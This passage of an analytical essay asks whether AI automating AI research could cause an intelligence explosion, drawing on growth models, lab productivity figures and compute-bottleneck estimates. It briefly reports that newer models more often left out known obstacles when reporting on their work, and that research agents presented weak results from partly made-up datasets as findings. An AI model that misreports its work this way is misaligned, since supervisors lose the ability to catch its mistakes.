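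ARC-AGI-3 provides a small part of that evidence. Within a single game, Astra learns the rules, keeps notes and uses them on later levels, and the large difference between the two harnesses shows how much good memory helps. But the knowledge is in the notes, and the model's parameters do not change. Perhaps notes are enough, since people also rely on files and manuals, and a model can read far more of them. But a surgeon cannot pass on their skill to a colleague by writing it down. The games take a person only minutes, so they provide little evidence of how well notes would work for an AI system over months. The results of 2026 have weakened Karpathy's objection less than the others discussed here.

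### Test scores and useful work

A system can have all the abilities a job requires and still be of little use if nobody can rely on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, treats reliability as something to measure in its own right. Part of reliability is outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An average score doesn't show this. An agent that scores 90% may always fail the same tenth of its tasks, so users can learn to avoid them, or it may fail at random, so users have to check everything.

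OpenAI gave a figure of this kind when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If it got each of the remaining questions right four times out of five, its average score would be 92.5%. A manager who saw only that average might think the model was nearly ready to work alone, even though it got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

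Factual recall is another weak point. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores knowledge and hallucination (confident false answers) together on a scale from −100 to +100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best result in November was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes OpenAI's finding that its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions make mistakes harder to catch, because a supervisor often has only the report to rely on.

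Progress also looks different from one test to another. In a like-for-like comparison on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. But The Next Web reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the version of Artificial Analysis's general index in use at launch. It hallucinated less, but did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. In *AI #197*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the field closely, judged that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways.

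These differences matter for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without publishing a result on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a successor to GDPval. That suggests improvement, but the new test is internal, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

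### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, one that doesn't depend on AI capability ceasing to grow. They think AI may eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but only as fast as institutions change. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because replacing the steam engine achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

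Their view would look wrong if hospitals or courts handed most of their central work to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it. The reliability figures above suggest why few would want to. A hospital can hardly let a system work unsupervised if it may answer the same question differently the next day.

The best reply is that developing superintelligence does not depend on hospitals and other slow adopters using AI. An AI company can use its own model in its own code as soon as the model works, with staff who know its weaknesses. It doesn't need a medical regulator's licence or a new factory. If AI can take over AI research, a few companies could produce far more capable systems while most of the economy was still learning to use the old ones. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce their revenue, leaving less money for more chips, but it would not directly slow the research.

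This reply works only if AI research can avoid the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They doubt that it can, partly because developers can learn some of what they need to know only when people use AI in the real world. A company can rewrite its training code overnight, but it may take years to find out whether an AI system gives good medical advice or manages a large project well. The objection is therefore strongest for abilities that depend on such slow feedback, and weakest for writing and testing the software used to build the next model.

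## Would AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

AI companies already use their own models to write and test the software behind the next ones. Whether this could set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the research AI can take over, and on whether the extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### How much of the work AI already does

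Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its engineers also merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A newer Anthropic measure tracks the share of all research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

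None of these numbers translates directly into faster progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it cheap to produce a lot of code of very low value. The 26% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds. If AI took over 26% of the work and people needed as long as before for the rest, output per person would rise by about 35%. (AI also helps with much of the rest, so the true gain could be larger.)

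Speeding up one part of a job also makes the slower parts matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code took half of an engineer's day and AI made it instant, the engineer could work only twice as fast until someone automated the other half.

OpenAI has published less data that outsiders can compare over time. It has reported the hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference, and says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance. In July 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks, but OpenAI's 81-page technical document on Sol does not mention this work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra fails research debugging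 problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company has reason to choose measures that make progress look rapid if it wants to convince investors, or slow if it fears regulation.

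### A test on unpublished papers

Outside researchers have mostly tested AI on problems that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. AI agents have beaten human experts on several of these. But a researcher also has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach has failed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so an AI agent could not look up the answers. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for chips and full web access to write its own paper on each question. The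 researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

The agents had started well, with ideas close to those of the human authors, but they dismissed them after trying them on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours both had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and neither spent even half of its model credit. They also asked AI reviewers for comments, as instructed, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats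 to the text.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a poor choice of model or software explains the result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI would transform society slowly, although it published the reviews so that others can check the judgement. A more serious limitation is that the models tested are no longer the best available. GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than Sol on unfamiliar games, might also do better here.

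AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence of research ability than it appears. In one case, researchers submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops often have lower standards than the main conference, and even main-conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

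Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. It compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This result is compatible with the two rejected papers, because choosing one step well is much easier than running a project for a week. Together they suggest that AI has taken over much of the work of carrying out research but still needs people to direct it.

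### A model of the feedback loop

An intelligence explosion would not be certain even if AI eventually took over all of the research, though I. J. Good thought it would be. Economists have long known that more researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people find the easy ideas first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that in farming, computer chips and drug development, it takes more and more researchers to keep progress going at the same rate.

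Chan and colleagues use a standard model from this branch of economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

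Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as software improves, because the easy ideas are gone. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

Full automation links the two sides. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate then becomes:

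growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

For their example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take:

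4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on the two exponents. The table below applies the same formula to other values, with the first doubling always taking 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Speed of progress afterwards |
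|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times the starting speed |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40 months | unchanged |
| 0.734 | 1.01 | 0.727 | 121% | 98 months | 0.18 times |

The top two rows have the same r, but progress accelerates much less in the second. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

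A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if they got in each other's way less as their number grew. Ord says λ is at most 1 in the original economic model. Perhaps the researchers' computers were also improving, and the estimates credit some of that benefit to the researchers.

### What if r is below 1?

The value of r in the last row, 0.727, is the lower end of one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges. Their central estimates for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide. Two include values below 1 (0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708), and only the third (1.069 to 3.212) lies wholly above 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration after full automation but does not rule out the opposite.

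The estimates themselves may also be wrong. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some better algorithms work well only at large scale, so r would probably be lower if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who wrote papers, which could bias the result either way. But most estimates could also be too low, because they leave out improvements made after pre-training, which have become very important, and the possibility that a more capable researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

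Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that the record already showed strongly diminishing returns. In his account, every experiment in self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He added that spending on AI research had grown almost fivefold since 2020, while yearly gains on MMLU, a popular benchmark, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. The ECI, which does not have this ceiling, has risen faster since 2024 than before. The absence of an explosion so far is also weak evidence against the model, which predicts one only once people are no longer needed for AI research. His point about experiments levelling off is stronger, because a low r would produce the same pattern on a small scale.

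Even with r below 1, the start of full automation could bring a burst of progress. Chan and colleagues begin their example at today's pace, which leaves out any sudden increase in labour when AI takes over the research. If labour jumped tenfold on that day, with the exponents in the last row of the table, progress would at first be more than five times as fast as before. It would then slow, returning to its old speed after about a year and a half. By then software would have improved about 460-fold, which would take more than three years at today's pace.

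Like the others, this calculation relies on a kind of model that economists have checked only against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows if such models hold when research labour multiplies within months. Some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available. Experiments also need chips, and the next section discusses whether a shortage of them would stop an intelligence explosion.

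### Are AI systems improving research fast enough already?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question differently. They ask how much more productive AI research has to become with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

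The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, including staff and experimental compute. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 is the slope from their earlier conversion of effective compute into ECI points. The gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To see why, suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient. The next model then scores about 0.065 points higher on the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points make research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

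Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, so the average gain per point is:

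4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold.

The fourfold gain is doubtful. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the 16 points would mean only about 4% per point. The staff in the first survey were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. In addition, people are only one input to research, and experiments take just as long to run when a programmer works four times as fast.

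The 15% threshold is no more certain. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The claimed 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If research inputs have instead been growing fivefold a year, perhaps because companies now run so many coding agents, the threshold rises to about 22%. There isn't enough data to tell which is closer to the truth.

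There is better reason to think that the gain per point is rising. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI researchers, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them a great deal. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues believe that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. Todd's more cautious view, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal.

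People who study the same figures also disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough, and says the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the figure at around eight. If Redwood Research is right, a real fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace of progress, which is one reason it doubts whether the gain is real.

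### How long does each round of improvement take?

With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, the doubling times add up to only about 19 months. Taken literally, their formula predicts infinitely good software two months after progress reaches ten times its original speed. They don't believe this, and Ord explains where such formulas are likely to go wrong.

The formulas treat progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement helped with the next one immediately. In practice, AI research proceeds in rounds. Researchers develop a better method, train a model with it and only then have a better model to work with. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that biologists use for the spread of populations and diseases. He shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

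- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The improvements, added together, grow without limit.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both. Suppose automated researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

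Whether capability becomes infinite by some date depends mostly on how quickly the rounds of improvement shorten. If they shorten fast enough, even a small, fixed gain per round is sufficient. But if every round takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when the rounds stay the same length. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the next triples it, the one after that quadruples it, and so on. Capability is then 120 times its starting level after one year and over 360,000 times after two, but it never becomes infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

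In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would have to make rounds much shorter or get several doublings from each one. They can shorten rounds by continuing to improve a model after pre-training instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient so that it reaches the same capability sooner. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects gains from this alone to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

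He therefore thinks an explosion could have several phases. Progress starts at the steady rate that human researchers can maintain. As AI takes over, rounds become shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds cannot shorten further, growth may settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate. Eventually it levels off as AI approaches some limit, which might be the best possible intelligence but could equally be the best that neural networks or the available training data allow.

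Slower growth of this kind would not necessarily be easier to manage. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing accelerated after that, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because that depends on what happens later. Passing the 15% threshold would therefore be evidence that progress had become self-reinforcing, but not of how long that would last. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

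### Progress in some abilities but not others

All these models treat software quality or capability as a single number, although AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI becomes extremely good at the narrow skills needed to improve its own algorithms, while its broader skills lag behind. Because the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, AI could improve faster and faster at optimising code, mathematics and similar tasks without becoming much better at running a company.

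This is plausible because developers now train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It is much harder to check whether a research question was worth asking. Ord points out that current methods might fail, even with unlimited compute, at tasks where nobody can write a clear rule for scoring the answer. The two rejected papers fit this pattern, since the agents managed the engineering but failed at the parts that required judgement.

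Acceleration might also stop early even in the narrow skills. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, because the other process needs as much compute as before. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the part that is holding it back.

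METR has seen something similar on a small scale. It had an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small language model, a contest in which people also compete. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but after it had spent a few thousand dollars, further spending brought little progress. The result comes from a single run on one task, and a better model might have kept finding improvements for longer.

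A narrow acceleration could also make AI look more advanced than it is. If a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR uses, its time horizon would be infinite. But the test does not measure whether a system can learn a new job or have an original idea, so the system might still be unable to do either.

But a narrow acceleration could quickly become a broad one if a system that searches only for better benchmark scores came across a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility.

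## Does a shortage of computing power stop an intelligence explosion?

Human and AI researchers both need chips to test their ideas. A company that automated its research overnight would still have the same number of chips, which its far larger workforce would have to share. How much the build-out matters depends on how much this would slow research. If better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, existing data centres may be enough, and delays at the next sites would hardly affect the outcome. If progress requires ever larger experiments, the pace of data-centre construction limits how fast AI can improve.

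Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, "even with fixed computing power". Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite extreme and assume that experimental compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or AI, achieve nothing. They call this assumption plausible but contestable. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If OpenAI's compute grows as slowly after 2028 as the company's own projections imply, AI in the model reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 rather than 2029.

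### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers might automate its work and suddenly have the equivalent of 100,000, with no more chips than before. The added researchers might make up for the lack of chips by wasting less compute, as Aschenbrenner expected. Economists would then call labour and compute substitutes, because plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If most of the added researchers had to wait for chips instead, labour and compute would be complements.

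The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more compute per researcher. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and at zero they work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this:

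F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. The table applies the formula to the imaginary laboratory, with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 320,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
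| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit. With these weights, the limit is 16 times the starting level for an elasticity of 0.8 and twice the starting level for an elasticity of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu combine this formula with the usual growth model of research, in which progress accelerates after full automation if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is above 1, the condition is unchanged. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, effort soon reaches its ceiling, and an explosion is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without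 AI.

Even the middle case could prevent an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to about a third of their original value. Their central estimates for r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, then fall below 1, to between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

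For a long time the main evidence on σ came from factories. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, questions how well that evidence applies to AI research. Whitfill and Wu therefore collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

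They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook and wages from financial statements, filling gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental rates as the price of compute. They then looked at how the companies responded to price changes, assuming that AI had done no research in those years.

The baseline version treats all research compute alike. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

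The other version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. If the company trains a model with ten times as much compute, an experiment at that scale also takes ten times as much. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these large experiments.

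The two versions differ on what happened to prices. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than wages. If compute became cheaper, as in the baseline, they were choosing to replace labour with it. The other version uses the price of one frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew faster than computation became cheaper. Companies that spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as these experiments became more expensive probably couldn't do without it.

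Which version is right depends on whether researchers need computing power in general or tests at frontier scale, so better statistics alone would not settle the question.

The estimates also depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. A wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, because the estimates depend on changes over time. If the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier version is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments that each company could run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly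 wrong".

They tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The frontier estimate does stay near or below zero. The baseline estimate is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, and 1.49 for the years from 2020, but it falls to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they calculate compute prices differently. That is slightly below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

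A reader of the forum version of *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* raised further problems. Companies may have bought chips to earn revenue from customers, or to stockpile them for automated research later. The main burden of hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new staff, which wages don't reflect. In either case, a company's purchases would be a poor guide to what its researchers need.

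### Do experiments have to be large?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published before these estimates, calls the general objection, that progress needs compute, one of the strongest against an explosion driven by software. It replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips.

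AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed partly agreed. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, they expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could learn much more from a limited amount of it, partly by running smaller experiments. It could also focus on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as changes to the software around a model. The interviews suggest that progress might become two to 20 times as fast. A year's progress would then take six months at the low end and less than three weeks at the high end.

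Whitfill and Wu point out a weakness in the claim about efficiency. Suppose a company's research chips can run three experiments the size of its largest training run, and its algorithms then become ten times as efficient. It can now repeat its old experiments with a tenth of the compute, so it can run 30. But the company will use the same algorithms to train a better model on its training chips. Matching the new model in an experiment takes as much compute as matching the old one did, so the company can still run only three such experiments. The efficiency gain helps research only if researchers can still learn from tests at the old level what will work at the new one.

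Small experiments are a stronger reply, but Whitfill and Wu show that they have to keep getting smaller relative to frontier models. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This could speed up research a great deal, but with a fixed stock of chips, the number of experiments can keep growing after that only if researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests, first at a ten-thousandth of full size and then below.

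Chan and colleagues think small experiments could show what will work in much larger models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could plausibly improve the methods. But they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. A test on tiny models, for example, would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage over older designs, which grows with model size. A careful researcher could still have noticed that trend and projected it forward. It is disputed whether such projections are reliable over many orders of magnitude, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

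Another objection is that research may still be far below its ceiling. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Forethought's note imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as an ordinary employee. Someone in that world could use the same formula to argue that even billions of superintelligent researchers would hardly speed up progress, because compute and labour are complements. They would clearly be wrong, since today's companies achieve far more than Bob could with the same chips. The ceilings of 2 and 16 in the table therefore depend on giving labour and compute equal weight at the start. If companies are currently much shorter of good researchers than of chips, automation could speed up research many times over before compute became the limit, even with a low elasticity.

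The elasticity may also change as the number of researchers grows. Whitfill has accepted in an online discussion that an explosion could begin while labour can still replace compute and stop once it no longer can. A shortage of chips might therefore limit how far an explosion goes without preventing it from starting. Some formal models do not allow for this. Tadepalli, for example, leaves experimental compute out of a recent model of the software explosion, but notes that it could be a strong complement to labour.

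### When AI pays for more chips

Over several years, the stock of chips grows. More capable AI earns more revenue, companies spend the revenue on chips, and the chips help them build more capable AI. The build-out is part of this loop, and AI can help to relieve a shortage of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such loops add up. Write ε(X, Z) for the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1%. A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves and C is AI capability. With chips and human labour fixed, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if:

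ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past improvements on new ones, including the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The second covers the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. If their total is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. If chips run short, AI adds less and less to research, so ε(Ȧ, C) falls and the acceleration may end.

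The condition becomes longer when revenue can buy more compute and data. Y is revenue, or the output of the whole economy. T, E and I are the compute for training, experiments and automated researchers, and D is data. The sum of the three loops has to exceed 1:

| Loop | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms, which improve AI | ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |
| AI earns revenue, which buys training compute and data | ε(Y, C) × (ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)) |
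| AI earns revenue, which buys compute for research | ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × (ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, I)) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

The formula assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to revenue. It also assumes that neither past algorithmic improvements nor the feedback loop through training compute and data could sustain an acceleration on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this longer condition, but their figures can be used for a rough estimate. They estimate that research productivity rises 9% with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a 1% rise in efficiency or training compute adds 0.065 points. The first loop therefore contributes about 0.6 (9 × 0.065).

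AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8% per point. If better AI explains all of that growth, the second loop contributes about 0.5, ignoring data. If compute also makes up two thirds of research spending, the third loop contributes about 0.3. The three loops together then contribute 1.4, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although the first loop alone falls well short.

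Less generous assumptions reverse the result. If half the growth in revenue came from customers finding new uses for existing AI models, the sum falls to about 1.0. If AI has also only doubled researchers' productivity, rather than quadrupling it as Anthropic's staff reported, the sum falls to about 0.7. AI companies currently pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their spending does not have to follow revenue.

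A sum above 1 would also not mean an explosion within months, because the money first has to be spent on making chips and building data centres. These loops could make progress accelerate over several years, at a pace that depends on construction.

### When AI improves the chips

AI could also increase the supply of compute more directly, by designing chips that do more computation for the same cost or by helping to build and run the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, but they suggest that software, the fastest loop, is the least likely to do so.

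The loops can work together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Suppose, for example, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, so progress accelerates in both.

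Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, but the result suggests that the loops overcome diminishing returns by a wide margin under these assumptions.

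The most demanding assumption is that AI fully automates software research, which it has not done. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

If these models are right, complementarity between researchers and chips would delay an intelligence explosion but might not prevent it. The build-out would matter more than it does in the software-only argument, and anything that stopped construction would slow AI progress.

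### Tests that vary researchers and compute separately

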